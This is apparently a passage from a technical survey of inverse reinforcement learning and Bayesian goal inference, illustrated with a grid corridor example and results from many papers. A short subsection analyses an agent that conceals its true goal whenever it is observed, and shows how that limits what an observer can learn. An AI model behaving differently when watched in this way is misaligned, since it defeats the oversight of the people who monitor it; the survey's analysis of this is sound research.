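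Potential shaping explains why. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.91 can't rule out a potential of 1,000 in cell 4, because under that factor it would never affect behaviour. The shaped reward adds 910 on entering the cell. If the agent's real discount factor is 0.90, only 900 of this cancels out, and the remaining 10 is a real bonus for entering cell 4, as large as the value of blue. The bonus can be arbitrarily large unless the potential is limited.

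Small errors in the observed policy can be just as damaging by this measure. An agent that goes right 51 per cent of the time slightly prefers blue, while one that goes right 49 per cent of the time slightly prefers red. The measure doesn't account for the size of a reward, so two nearly indifferent agents can count as opposites. This is a strict standard for an observer who only needs to predict what the agent will do.

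Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They also found a bad worst case, in which a tiny error in the model leads to a very large error in the reward. But to construct it, they had to alter the agent's behaviour at exactly the actions that appear in the recordings. Under more natural conditions, they proved that

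$$E\left[\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c}\,D$$

where $\tilde\theta$ and $\theta^*$ are the inferred and true reward parameters, and $D$ is the average difference between the assumed and actual action probabilities, measured by KL divergence. Halving the error in the model halves the bound. The constant $c$ comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it requires that raising the reward for chocolate never makes someone who prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which the condition fails.

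Their experiments supported the bound. In grids where agents slipped 30 per cent of the time, they simulated people who underestimated the slipping or cared too little about the future. Small errors in the observer's model led to small errors in the inferred reward. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a policy to imitate them. The inferred reward steadily improved as they moved the observer's model from a near-perfect player towards this imitation.

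The two sets of results are compatible. Hong and colleagues assumed that unlimited data would identify a single reward, which Skalse and Abate point out is false in most real cases. The unknown reward in Hong and colleagues' experiments was also just one number, either the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad, so it could not include a hidden potential in cell 4. Skalse and Abate mostly allow any reward, and acknowledge that restricting the rewards might avoid some of their negative results. An observer with good grounds for a short list of possible goals can therefore use a rough model of the agent, but someone fitting an unrestricted reward needs the dynamics and the discount factor to be right.

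### Bounding the mistakes without explaining them

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) have the observer state how far each agent may fall short of the best possible total reward, without specifying how the agent goes wrong. The observer then keeps every reward consistent with all of these limits.

Suppose one agent walks right from cell 3 and another walks left from cell 1, and the observer assumes that neither falls short of optimal by more than 1. The first walk implies that red is worth at most 1 more than blue, and the second that blue is worth at most 5 more than red. Each walk narrows the range of possible values, even if neither agent is optimal.

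Kim and colleagues tested this on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 shortcut portals. Each simulated agent knew how to use only one portal. The researchers measured how far the truly best policy fell short under the inferred reward, so 0 is a perfect score. As the number of agents rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With maximum entropy IRL it barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method assigns high reward to whatever the agents do often, including their shared mistakes.

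They also trained a small language model on examples from five simulated agents, each able to use one of five arithmetic tools. The inferred reward was higher for a fully correct answer than for a nearly correct one 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for maximum entropy IRL. Ranking the answers at random would give 50 per cent.

The limits serve as a normative assumption. A tight limit excludes the perverse agent, because it pursues the worst outcome and so falls far short of the best one. But the method may discard the true reward if the observer sets a limit too tight, and almost any reward fits if the limits are too loose. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking performance on validation data. This is reasonable for training a system, but harder for an onlooker who has no independent measure of success. The method also assumes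 that all the agents share one reward.

### Agents that know someone is watching

Each of these models assumes that the agent acts as it would if it were alone. That is often a safe assumption for old GPS logs or hidden-camera footage. With $\beta = 1$, an unaware agent goes right from cell 3 with probability 0.881 if it wants blue and 0.119 if it wants red. Each walk to the right is therefore 7.4 times as probable if the agent wants blue, and after ten such walks the ratio is almost 500 million to one.

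An agent trying to teach the observer may act differently. In cooperative IRL, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, a person knows the reward, a robot doesn't, and both try to maximise it. The person may do best by giving up some reward now to show the robot what matters. In the corridor, a teacher could walk left from cell 3 to cell 1, then turn round and walk to blue. The detour adds four steps, but it shows that the agent would rather walk five steps to blue than one step to red, so blue must be worth at least 4 more than red. An observer who assumes the agent is unaware of being watched would misread the same run as confusion or a liking for cell 1.

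An agent that hides its aim makes its behaviour less informative. If an agent that wants red imitates one that wants blue whenever someone is watching, both go right with probability 0.881, so the observed walks contain no evidence about which object the agent wants.

Even the possibility of concealment limits what an observer can learn. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that an agent that wants red would hide this in every run. One walk to the right is then only 1.8 times as probable if the agent wants blue as if it wants red. After ten such walks the ratio is about 2, and it never rises above 2 however many runs the observer records, because a red-seeking agent that always hid its goal would produce the same recordings. To learn more, the observer needs runs in which the agent thought it was unobserved, or situations where keeping up the pretence would require the agent to give up more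 than it is willing to.

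## Inferring goals by inverting a planner

A planner starts from a goal and works out what to do. Bayesian inverse planning does this for several possible goals, then compares the results with what the agent did. It is closely related to IRL and usually relies on the Boltzmann model, but the observer typically considers a short list of goals and assigns a probability to each. *AutoToM* (2025) applies the same idea to other hidden mental states, such as beliefs.

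### The procedure in the corridor

The observer needs a model of the environment and a list of candidate goals. The procedure is:

1. Give each goal a prior probability.
2. For each goal, use a planner to find the cost of reaching it after each available action.
3. Turn these costs into action probabilities with the Boltzmann formula.
4. Multiply the probabilities of the observed actions to get the likelihood of each goal.
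5. Multiply each likelihood by the prior, and rescale so that the results sum to 1.

The last two steps are Bayes' rule:

$$P(g \mid a_1,\dots,a_t) \propto P(g)\prod_{i=1}^{t} P(a_i \mid s_i, g)$$

Suppose the two candidate goals in the corridor are reaching blue in cell 6 and reaching red in cell 0, with equal priors and a cost of 1 per step. From cell 3, an agent heading for blue needs three steps if it goes right and five if it first goes left. With $\beta = 1$, the difference of 2 means it goes right with probability $e^2/(e^2+1) = 0.881$. An agent heading for red goes right with probability 0.119. After one step right, the probability that the goal is blue is 0.881/(0.881 + 0.119) = 0.881. The action probabilities are the same in cell 4, so a second step right raises the probability of blue to 0.881²/(0.881² + 0.119²) = 0.982.

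| Steps observed | Probability of blue, β = 0.5 | Probability of blue, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Right | 0.731 | 0.881 |
| Right, right | 0.881 | 0.982 |
| Right, right, left | 0.731 | 0.881 |

An observer who assumes a noisier agent learns less from each step. Here, two steps at $\beta = 0.5$ provide as much evidence as one at $\beta = 1$. The observer's conclusion also depends on the prior. If the observer initially gives blue a probability of only 0.1, two steps right at $\beta = 1$ raise it to 0.86.

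The observer predicts the agent's next action by averaging over the goals. After one step right at $\beta = 1$, the probability of another step right is 0.881 × 0.881 + 0.119 × 0.119 = 0.79. If someone then swaps the objects and returns the agent to cell 3, the planner recalculates the costs and the observer predicts a step left with probability 0.79.

Some actions don't help distinguish between goals. For example, if the objects were in cells 5 and 6, a step right from cell 3 would be equally likely for either goal. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) uses the term "critical decision points" for states where the likely actions differ clearly between candidate goals. Its version of Bayes' rule averages over several policies for each goal, since a person may reach the same goal in more than one way.

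### Comparing the method with human judgements

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested whether people infer goals this way. They showed 16 people animations of "aliens" moving across a grid towards one of three marked goals. A wall stood in the way, sometimes with a gap in it. Each animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was.

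In a second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer path and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people saw complete paths and rated two possible paths from a new starting point. The table shows how the average ratings correlated with the predictions of three inverse planning models and of a simple rule that the goal is whatever the alien last moved towards.

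| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | New path |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Goal with a possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The simple rule did almost as well as the best model in the first experiment, since most paths pointed clearly to one goal. The trials with a gap in the wall are more informative. When an alien went around the wall instead of through the gap, people rated goal A nearly twice as likely as goal B, even though the alien's latest steps fitted both equally well. If it had wanted B, it would have gone through the gap. The simple rule rated A and B about equally because it ignores the route the alien did not take.

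No single model of goals best fitted people's judgments in all three experiments. People allowed for changes of goal in the first two, while in the third they inferred a subgoal if an alien repeatedly went out of its way to pass through the same square. The researchers fitted $\beta$ to the ratings, and the best model's value was 2 in the first experiment, 0.5 in the second and 5 in the third. The results are good evidence that people infer goals in roughly this way, but they don't establish which goals or $\beta$ an observer should assume in a new setting.

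These models assume that the agent knows its surroundings. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) drops that assumption. In its main example, a student leaves his office for lunch and can see a Korean food truck nearby. He walks past it to look behind a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. People conclude that he wanted Mexican food most and thought a Mexican truck might be behind the building, although no Mexican truck appears in the scene.

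The researchers' model reaches the same conclusion by evaluating combinations of desires and initial beliefs. For each combination, it calculates what the student would see, how he would update his beliefs, and how he would then plan. The researchers compared the model with two simplified versions and with a rule based on motion cues. In one experiment, 16 people rated desires and beliefs in 73 scenarios. In another, people knew the agent's preferences and had to infer the locations of three food carts from how the agent searched.

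| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Cart locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent already knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion cues | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The motion cues matched the full model on beliefs, but they needed ten fitted weights for that experiment and 48 for the one with carts. The 0.91 for desires comes mostly from differences between the seven types of scenario. Within each type, the model's finer predictions about desires had almost no relation to people's ratings. The researchers excluded five scenarios that made no sense for a rational agent, so the experiment doesn't show how people judge irrational behaviour.

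The experiment with carts shows that an observer who knows what an agent wants can use its behaviour to learn about the environment. In the corridor, if an agent known to prefer red walks to blue, its choice suggests that something blocks the way to red.

### Plans that fail

The Boltzmann model describes an agent that knows the best plan but sometimes slips when acting. People also make mistakes in the planning itself. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, model an agent that looks ahead until it has explored a limited, random number of states, heads for a promising one, and then plans again. Their algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), infers the goals of such agents:

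1. Create a set of hypotheses, each with one of the candidate goals.
2. When a new observation arrives, extend any hypothesis whose plan has run out by simulating another limited search.
3. Give more weight to the hypotheses that predicted the observation.
4. Add up the weights for each goal.

One test environment for SIPS is a maze with locked doors, gems and single-use keys. In one run, the agent uses a key to get closer to the blue gem when it should have collected two other keys first. The agent can no longer reach the gem, but SIPS still identifies the gem as its goal. A method that assumes the agent can always reach its goal would rule out the gem.

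In a pilot study, eight people judged the agent's goal in ten runs through this maze, six of which were inefficient or failed. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with the inferences from SIPS and at 0.51 with those from Bayesian IRL, which used the Boltzmann model. In one run, the agent turned back to fetch a second key, which it needed only for the blue gem. Bayesian IRL continued to favour the yellow gem, because under Boltzmann noise an agent is fairly likely to undo its earlier steps.

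The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after three-quarters of a run, on four tasks. One version of Bayesian IRL had an unrealistic advantage, because it was given in advance the states that the runs would visit and could concentrate its calculations there.

| Task | Goals | SIPS | Bayesian IRL | Bayesian IRL with advance knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
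| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Detecting network intrusions | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

The scores of 33 and 5 per cent are what guessing would give. Ordinary Bayesian IRL has to find a policy for every goal, and in the larger environments its calculations had not converged after 250,000 updates. When given advance knowledge, Bayesian IRL beat SIPS on all four tasks at this stage, although SIPS was ahead on three of them when only a quarter of the run was visible. The advantage of SIPS here is therefore mostly that it needs less computation. In the intrusion task, SIPS averaged 28 seconds per step, compared with almost 18 minutes for ordinary Bayesian IRL.

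The inefficient runs in this comparison came from the same planning model that SIPS assumes. On runs by five people, SIPS ranked the true goal first 79 per cent of the time in the maze and 73 per cent in the block task.

### A hierarchical model that solves BIB

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built a Bayesian model for BIB in 2022 that adds priors over an agent's lasting traits. The model is hierarchical because these traits determine the agent's goal and behaviour in each trial. The traits are the agent's preferences, which give the probability that it will choose each object, and its efficiency, the $\beta$ of the Boltzmann formula.

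The prior over preferences is flat, so before any trials all objects are equally likely choices. With two objects, if the agent has chosen blue in $k$ of $n$ trials, the probability that it will choose blue next is

$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

This is 2/3 after one walk to blue and 0.9 after eight. It is 0.5 again for a new agent, as the multiple-agents task requires.

The model allows five values between 0.2 and 0.8 for the agent's efficiency, $\beta$, with a prior that mildly favours efficient agents. Eight direct walks from cell 3 to blue contain 24 steps. Each step has a probability of 0.832 if $\beta$ is 0.8 and 0.599 if it is 0.2, so the walks favour the higher value by about 2,700 to one. If an agent wanders during familiarisation, the model infers a low $\beta$, so the agent's later detours are not surprising.

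If an object is out of reach, the model removes it from the possible goals and rescales the other probabilities. For example, if the blue object has a probability of 0.9 and the red one 0.1, enclosing the blue object raises the red one's probability to 1. The model then predicts that the agent will walk to the red object, so that walk isn't evidence that the agent's preferences have changed.

Instead of prediction error, the model uses three measures of surprise:

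- how far the probabilities of the possible goals move during the test trial
- how far the probabilities of the possible efficiencies move
- how improbable an observation is, given everything seen so far

It measures the first two by total variation, half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. Suppose the probability of blue is 0.9 at the start of the test trial, and $\beta$ is 0.8. If the agent takes three steps to red, the probability of blue falls to 0.07, a change of 0.83. If it takes three steps to blue, the probability rises to 0.999, a change of 0.1.

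A logistic function turns each measure into a plausibility between 0 and 1. With the published weights, the walk to red gets 0.02 on the first measure and the walk to blue gets 0.99. (The printed formula has the wrong sign in the exponent, which would reverse these values.) The model multiplies the three plausibilities, so one large surprise is enough to make a trial implausible.

It scored 99.7 on preference, 99.2 on multiple agents, 99.7 on inaccessible goals and 96.6 on irrational agents. It scored 99.7 when a barrier blocked the object, compared with 62.9 for the best of the three main baselines. The best baseline beat it by one to four points on three tests where always predicting the shortest path is enough. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues did not test the surprise measures separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

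### What took the place of access to the environment

The model never sampled BIB's environment, but its authors supplied much of what sampling would have provided, as well as information that sampling would not have given:

- **The dynamics.** They wrote rules for moving between cells, picking up a key and using it in a lock. The rules simplify BIB's continuous movement to a grid and make an unlocked barrier vanish at once. The planner could then search this copy of the environment as often as it needed to.
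- **The possible goals.** The model considers only the objects in the scene. It therefore can't conclude that an agent wants to be in a particular place, which was the mistake BC-MLP made.
- **The state.** The model read the agent's identity and position from BIB's scene files. A variant that had to extract this information from 3D scenes performed about as well on another version of the benchmark, so this help may not have been essential.
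- **Examples of surprising behaviour.** The researchers generated 220 artificial episodes to tune the logistic functions for the first two surprise measures, and set the third by hand. The baselines had no such examples.

The comparison with the baselines is therefore uneven. The model's scores show that a few correct assumptions about agents are enough to solve BIB, but they don't show that a program could learn those assumptions from the recordings.

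Built-in knowledge also helped on *AGENT*, whose planner baseline, BIPaCK, combines Bayesian inverse planning with a physics simulation. The other baseline, a network based on ToMnet, was reasonably accurate when its test scenes resembled its training scenes. It did much worse in new physical situations and in related but different scenarios, where BIPaCK did better.

Several recent methods automate some of this preparation. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), a language model proposes the candidate preferences and inverse planning weighs them. *AutoToM* proposes a model of the agent, including which mental states matter, and adjusts it as needed.

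*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) replaces the planner with short programs that might describe the agent's behaviour. A language model writes the programs, and Bayes' rule weights them by how well they predict the agent's actions. In the corridor, one program might be "always step right" and another "step towards blue". Both predict the same actions until someone swaps the objects, so before then only the prior can favour one over the other.

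### Preferences from a single snapshot

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) showed that an observer who knows the environment's dynamics may be able to infer an agent's preferences without seeing any behaviour. If a vase is still intact in a room where someone has been walking around, that person probably took care not to break it. The paper's algorithm finds the reward that makes the observed state most probable, taking into account every sequence of actions that could have led to it.

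Suppose a photograph shows the agent in cell 5 of the corridor, and the observer knows that it started in cell 3 two steps earlier. The agent must have gone right twice, so with $\beta = 1$ the probability of blue is 0.982, the same as with a video. If the observer doesn't know the starting cell and considers all of them equally likely, the probability falls to 0.881, because the agent may have started in cell 5, stepped left and come back. If the floor is a conveyor belt that carries everything to the right, the photograph gives no evidence of what the agent wants. The observer can't learn about the belt from one photograph, so it has to know the dynamics already.

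Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm in small grid worlds with known dynamics and hand-chosen features. The robot's instructions left out something its user, Alice, cared about. It inferred from an intact vase that it should not break vases on its way to a door. When it saw two apples in a previously empty basket, it inferred that Alice wanted apples and began picking them without being told to.

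In another room, the vase was far from any route Alice would have taken, so the unbroken vase was no evidence that she cared about it, and the robot broke it. When the researchers made the robot uncertain about where Alice had started, it avoided the vase, because from some starting points her shortest route would have gone through it.

The robot also has to know roughly how long Alice had been acting. If it assumes only one or two steps, almost any preference fits what it sees. If it assumes 100 steps, two apples look like a poor harvest, so it concludes that she doesn't care much about apples. Overestimating the time did less harm to inferences about what to avoid, because the longer a vase has survived, the stronger the evidence that she wants it intact.

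People make similar inferences from traces of behaviour. *Mental state inference from indirect evidence through Bayesian event reconstruction*, by Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger, gives the examples of a chewed pencil, which suggests its owner was anxious, and an open door, which suggests someone left in a hurry.

### Goal recognition and learned habits

Researchers in automated planning call the same problem "goal recognition". In 2009 and 2010, Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner showed how to solve it with general-purpose planners. Roughly, a goal becomes less probable the more the observed actions would lengthen an agent's plan for reaching it.

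In the corridor, the shortest plan for blue that starts with a step right takes 3 steps, the minimum for blue. The shortest plan for red with the same first step takes 5, which is 2 more than necessary. If each extra step makes a plan $e$ times less probable, the probability of blue is $1/(1+e^{-2}) = 0.881$, the same as before. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) still uses this approach, combining an explicit prior over goals with a Boltzmann model of how efficiently the observed actions serve each goal.

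These methods go wrong when an agent has habits that a planner would not predict. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) gives the example of someone who can reach a grocery shop by going north and then east, or east and then north. Both routes take equally long, but this person always goes north first to walk through a park. If they set off east, they are probably going to work, which lies to the south-east. A planner that uses only the distances would rate the shop just as likely.

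GRAIL learns such habits from recordings of earlier trips. It trains a separate policy for each goal by imitation learning, then compares the start of a new trip with what each policy would have done and infers the goal whose policy fits best. No version of GRAIL needs a planner. The versions that use GAIL and adversarial IRL need rollouts, but only during training, and the version that uses behaviour cloning needs none.

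The researchers tested GRAIL on a 9 × 9 grid against GRAQL, which uses RL to learn how to reach each goal. The F1 scores below combine two kinds of classification error and equal 1 when there are no errors. Each method had seen the first 30 per cent of a run. The inefficient agents made unnecessary turns before each action.

| Agents | Goals | GRAQL | GRAIL, cloning | GRAIL, GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
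| Efficient | 2 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Efficient | 6 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Inefficient | 2 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Inefficient | 6 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.79 |

Cloning did better than GRAQL on inefficient agents and worse on efficient ones, as one would expect, because GRAQL's assumption is correct for efficient agents and GRAIL has to learn their behaviour from only seven recordings per goal. In a separate test modelled on the walk through the park, all versions of GRAIL scored 1, while GRAQL scored between about 0.3 and 0.5. That test was easy for a method that had learned the agent's habits, because the agent set off north for one goal and east for the other.

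GRAIL needs labelled recordings instead of knowledge of the dynamics, so someone has to know where the agent was going on each earlier trip. It can only infer goals for which it has such recordings, and Elhadad and colleagues did not test it in environments whose dynamics had changed. If the park closes, the recorded walks no longer show which way the person will go to the shop, but a planner with an updated map can still predict the route.

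## When one model must cover many agents

Most IRL methods fit one reward function to one agent. In BIB, every episode brings a new agent with only eight familiarisation trials, and each task has 1,000 episodes. An observer with a simulator could fit a separate reward to each agent, but eight trials are very little data. Each fit also has to solve a planning problem at every update, so if every agent takes 20 updates, 1,000 agents require solving 20,000 planning problems. Fitting each agent separately also ignores what the agents have in common. Even if the first 999 all took the shortest path and kept the same goals, the fit for the thousandth wouldn't use that information.

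### Eight walks to blue, eight to red

Fitting one model to recordings of several agents can hide their individual preferences. Suppose one agent in the corridor goes to blue in all eight of its trials, and another goes to red in all eight. With a uniform prior, as in the Bayesian model for BIB, separate estimates give each agent a 0.9 chance of repeating its choice. Pooling the sixteen trials gives (8 + 1)/(16 + 2) = 0.5 for both, which describes an agent with no preference, although each of these agents has one.

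A newcomer should also get 0.5, in this case because the observer knows nothing about it. After the newcomer walks to blue once, a separate estimate for it rises to 0.67. The pooled estimate rises only to 10/19 = 0.53, because pooling counts the sixteen earlier walks as evidence about the newcomer.

Separate estimates, though, ignore the fact that both earlier agents were completely consistent, which suggests that the newcomer probably will be too. A hierarchical observer can learn this by comparing possible populations. Suppose it considers two that are equally likely at first. In one, half the agents always go to blue and half always go to red. In the other, every probability of choosing blue is equally common. An agent's eight identical choices have a probability of 1/2 in the first population and 1/9 in the second, so after seeing two such agents, the observer should consider the first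 population about 20 times as likely as the second.

| Chance of blue on the next walk | Separate | Pooled | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that took blue eight times | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.995 |
| Agent that took red eight times | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Newcomer, no walks yet | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Newcomer, after one walk to blue | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.98 |

The BIB model is also hierarchical, but it starts each new agent from the same prior over preferences, so it doesn't learn from earlier agents in this way.

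Pooling data from several agents makes sense when they share a goal. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), for instance, assumes that all demonstrators mix the same optimal behaviour with the same suboptimal behaviour and differ only in the proportions. Under that assumption, more demonstrators provide more evidence about one optimal policy.

### Agents that act at the same time

If two agents are in the corridor together, even separate estimates can be wrong. Suppose both start in cell 3 and value blue at 10 and red at 8, but neither gets a reward if both reach the same object. If one goes to blue, the other does best by going to red, which earns 8 − 3 = 5 instead of −3. An observer who fits a single-agent model to the second agent will conclude that it prefers red.

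Either agent could take blue, so there are two equilibria, outcomes in which neither agent can do better by changing only its own choice. Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath (2023) point out in *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning* that multiple equilibria add to the usual ambiguity of IRL, and that the agents may also be adapting to partners whose goals they don't know. Their method starts from a list of possible reward functions and estimates what each agent could have inferred about its teammate. It then runs maximum entropy IRL on one agent at a time while simulating the other. In a simulated search-and-rescue task, the results depended heavily on the list. When the list included goals opposite to the teammates' real ones, the IRL step did not converge.

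More recordings may not help, because if the first agent always takes blue, the second never shows what it would do if blue were free. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) proves that in some games, recordings of one fixed pair of policies can't guarantee an inferred reward accurate enough to plan against the other player, even with unlimited data. The paper's remedy is for one player to vary its policy and see how the other responds, which an onlooker can't do.

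BIB doesn't raise these problems, because its agents act in turn. The methods below are for that simpler case.

### Clustering by intention

An observer who doesn't know which recordings share a goal can try to sort them. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, do this with expectation-maximisation, a standard procedure for data with missing labels:

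1. Choose a number of clusters $K$, and give each a random reward function and a share of the recordings.
2. For each recording, calculate the probability that it came from each cluster, using the Boltzmann model.
3. Refit each cluster's reward by IRL, weighting each recording by its probability of belonging there.
4. Update the shares and return to step 2.

In one test, twelve paths crossed a 5 × 5 grid with puddles. Five came from an expert who avoided the puddles and seven from one who ignored them. The researchers set $K$, the number of clusters, to 5, and the program found two distinct policies and three copies, so setting $K$ too high did no harm here. But ten rounds with five clusters meant 50 IRL fits for twelve paths, and each fit required known dynamics. Clustering saves work later, when a new agent arrives in the same environment and the observer only has to work out which cluster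 it belongs to.

In a driving simulator, a person imitated four styles. In one, the driver avoided collisions but didn't mind leaving the road. Given a new recording in that style, the clustering method did better than learning from that recording alone or from all the recordings pooled.

To choose its own actions, the program averages the clusters' rewards, weighted by how probable each cluster is. This maximises the expected reward, but the averaged reward can predict the agent's actions poorly. If half of all agents value blue at 10 and red at 0, and the other half the reverse, the average reward is 5 for each object. From cell 2, which is closer to red, an agent with that reward and $\beta = 1$ would go right only 12 per cent of the time, but about half of the real agents would. To predict actions, an observer should average the clusters' predictions instead.

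Clustering also needs recordings that each contain more than one informative choice. Suppose the observer has the sixteen direct walks but doesn't know which agent made which. A model with two equal clusters, one that always goes to blue and one that always goes to red, gives every walk a probability of 0.5. A model with a single cluster of agents that pick an object at random gives the same probabilities, so the walks can't distinguish the two models. They could if the observer knew which eight walks the same agent made.

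*Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) notes that this kind of clustering is limited to discrete states and small sets of features, and cites work from 2012 that lets the data determine the number of clusters. In *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026) address both limits with CoMI-IRL, which trains a transformer to place similar trajectories close together, groups neighbouring ones, and only then fits a reward to each group.

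The CoMI-IRL paper compares its method with Ess-InfoGAIL, which learns clusters and rewards together but needs the number of clusters in advance and a few labelled demonstrations. For a simulated hopping robot with three behaviours, Ess-InfoGAIL's clusters matched the true ones perfectly when it was set to find three, scoring 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its score fell to 0.58 with six clusters and 0.42 with twelve. CoMI-IRL scored 1 without being given the number of clusters.

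However, clusters of similar behaviour may not match the agents' goals. On a robot arm with six targets, CoMI-IRL found twelve clusters, because the arm could reach each target with its elbow bent either way. Mone and colleagues see this as an advantage, since it reveals strategies nobody had labelled, but it splits each goal in two for an observer who wants to know the goal. The true reward ignored the elbow. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match to that reward, the rewards for single clusters scored 0.71, compared with 0.62 for Ess-InfoGAIL with the correct number of clusters. Combining the clusters for each target reduced the distance to 0.54, but an observer would have to know which clusters to combine. Clustering can also group agents with different goals. The agents that value red at 8 and at 2 behave alike from cell 3, so no clustering of those walks could separate them.

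CoMI-IRL removes the need to know the number of goals, but each cluster still needs its own IRL fit with rollouts, and the tests used 100 demonstrations of each behaviour. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) adds some sharing between clusters by learning one set of constraints for everyone and separate preferences for each group. For example, if agents with different goals all walk around the same patch of floor, the patch becomes a shared constraint that doesn't have to be learned separately for each group.

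### A prior over the population

Clustering assumes a limited number of goals, whereas every agent may want something slightly different. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, instead treat each agent's reward as a draw from an unknown population, and learn about the population and the agents together. The simplest version of their algorithm works as follows:

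1. Sample a possible population, meaning a distribution of rewards and of rationality parameters.
2. For each recording, sample a reward and a $\beta$ from that population and compute the resulting Boltzmann policy.
3. Multiply the probabilities that these policies give to the recorded actions. The product is the weight of the sample.
4. Repeat many times, then average the sampled rewards using the weights.

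This is the hierarchical calculation from the corridor, with full reward functions in place of the chance of choosing blue. It helps with short recordings but doesn't reduce computation, because step 2 requires planning for every recording in every sample, using known dynamics or a probability distribution over them. Since the weight is a product over all the agents, one bad guess can make a whole sample useless. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf also tried samplers that adjust earlier guesses instead of starting again.

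They tested the method on randomly generated environments with one 50-step demonstration per task. With 20 tasks, it produced better policies than an otherwise similar model that assumed a single shared reward. As they added tasks, the hierarchical model improved and the single-reward model slowly got worse. The test favoured the hierarchical model because the true rewards came from the kind of population it assumes. Still, the single-reward model's decline shows that pooling demonstrations can make policies worse as data is added.

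### Meta-learning: MandRIL

Meta-learning trains a program on many tasks so that it can learn a new one from a few examples. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to IRL in an algorithm called MandRIL, which learns a good starting point $\theta$ for the weights of a reward network:

1. Pick several training tasks and split each task's demonstrations into two sets.
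2. For each task, start from $\theta$ and take one or a few gradient steps of maximum entropy IRL on the first set.
3. Measure how improbable the resulting reward makes the second set.
4. Change $\theta$ to reduce the total from all the tasks, and return to step 1.

The starting point doesn't have to be a good reward for any task. In the corridor, it could value blue and red equally, as long as a few gradient steps are enough to make it value one more than the other.

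MandRIL uses no rollouts, but it needs the dynamics throughout because it computes each gradient by planning. For a new task, it takes up to 20 gradient steps and plans again at each one, so it shortens the inner loop for each new agent but doesn't remove it.

Xu and colleagues first trained MandRIL on 1,000 tasks in a grid seen from above, where an agent walks to one object, avoids two others and prefers dirt to grass. The reward network received only images of the grid. After a few demonstrations of a new task, the reward it inferred had to stay correct when the objects moved. MandRIL did better than IRL trained from scratch, which needed about 20 demonstrations to catch up.

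The next experiment used 1,004 tasks in simulated houses, with five demonstrations of each new task. In each task, the agent either walked to a target or fetched an object and took it elsewhere. The table shows the percentage of new tasks in which the best policy for the inferred reward succeeded.

| Method | Fetching, familiar houses | Walking, familiar houses | Fetching, new houses | Walking, new houses |
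|---|---|---|---|---|
| MandRIL | 52.3 | 90.7 | 56.3 | 91.0 |
| IRL from scratch | 42.4 | 87.9 | 48.1 | 89.9 |
| IRL after pooled training | 37.3 | 83.7 | 38.3 | 89.7 |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.4 | 8.2 | 3.7 | 12.0 |

The third method trained one reward on all the tasks together and then adjusted it to the new task. It did worse than starting from scratch, so the adjustment didn't undo the harm from pooling. Most of MandRIL's advantage was on fetching tasks. For familiar houses, the paper reports overall scores of 77.3 for MandRIL and 65.4 for IRL from scratch, but MandRIL's 77.3 doesn't match its scores for each type of task. The other methods' scores imply that about half the tasks were walking, which would put MandRIL's overall score at about 72.

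### Meta-learning: PEMIRL

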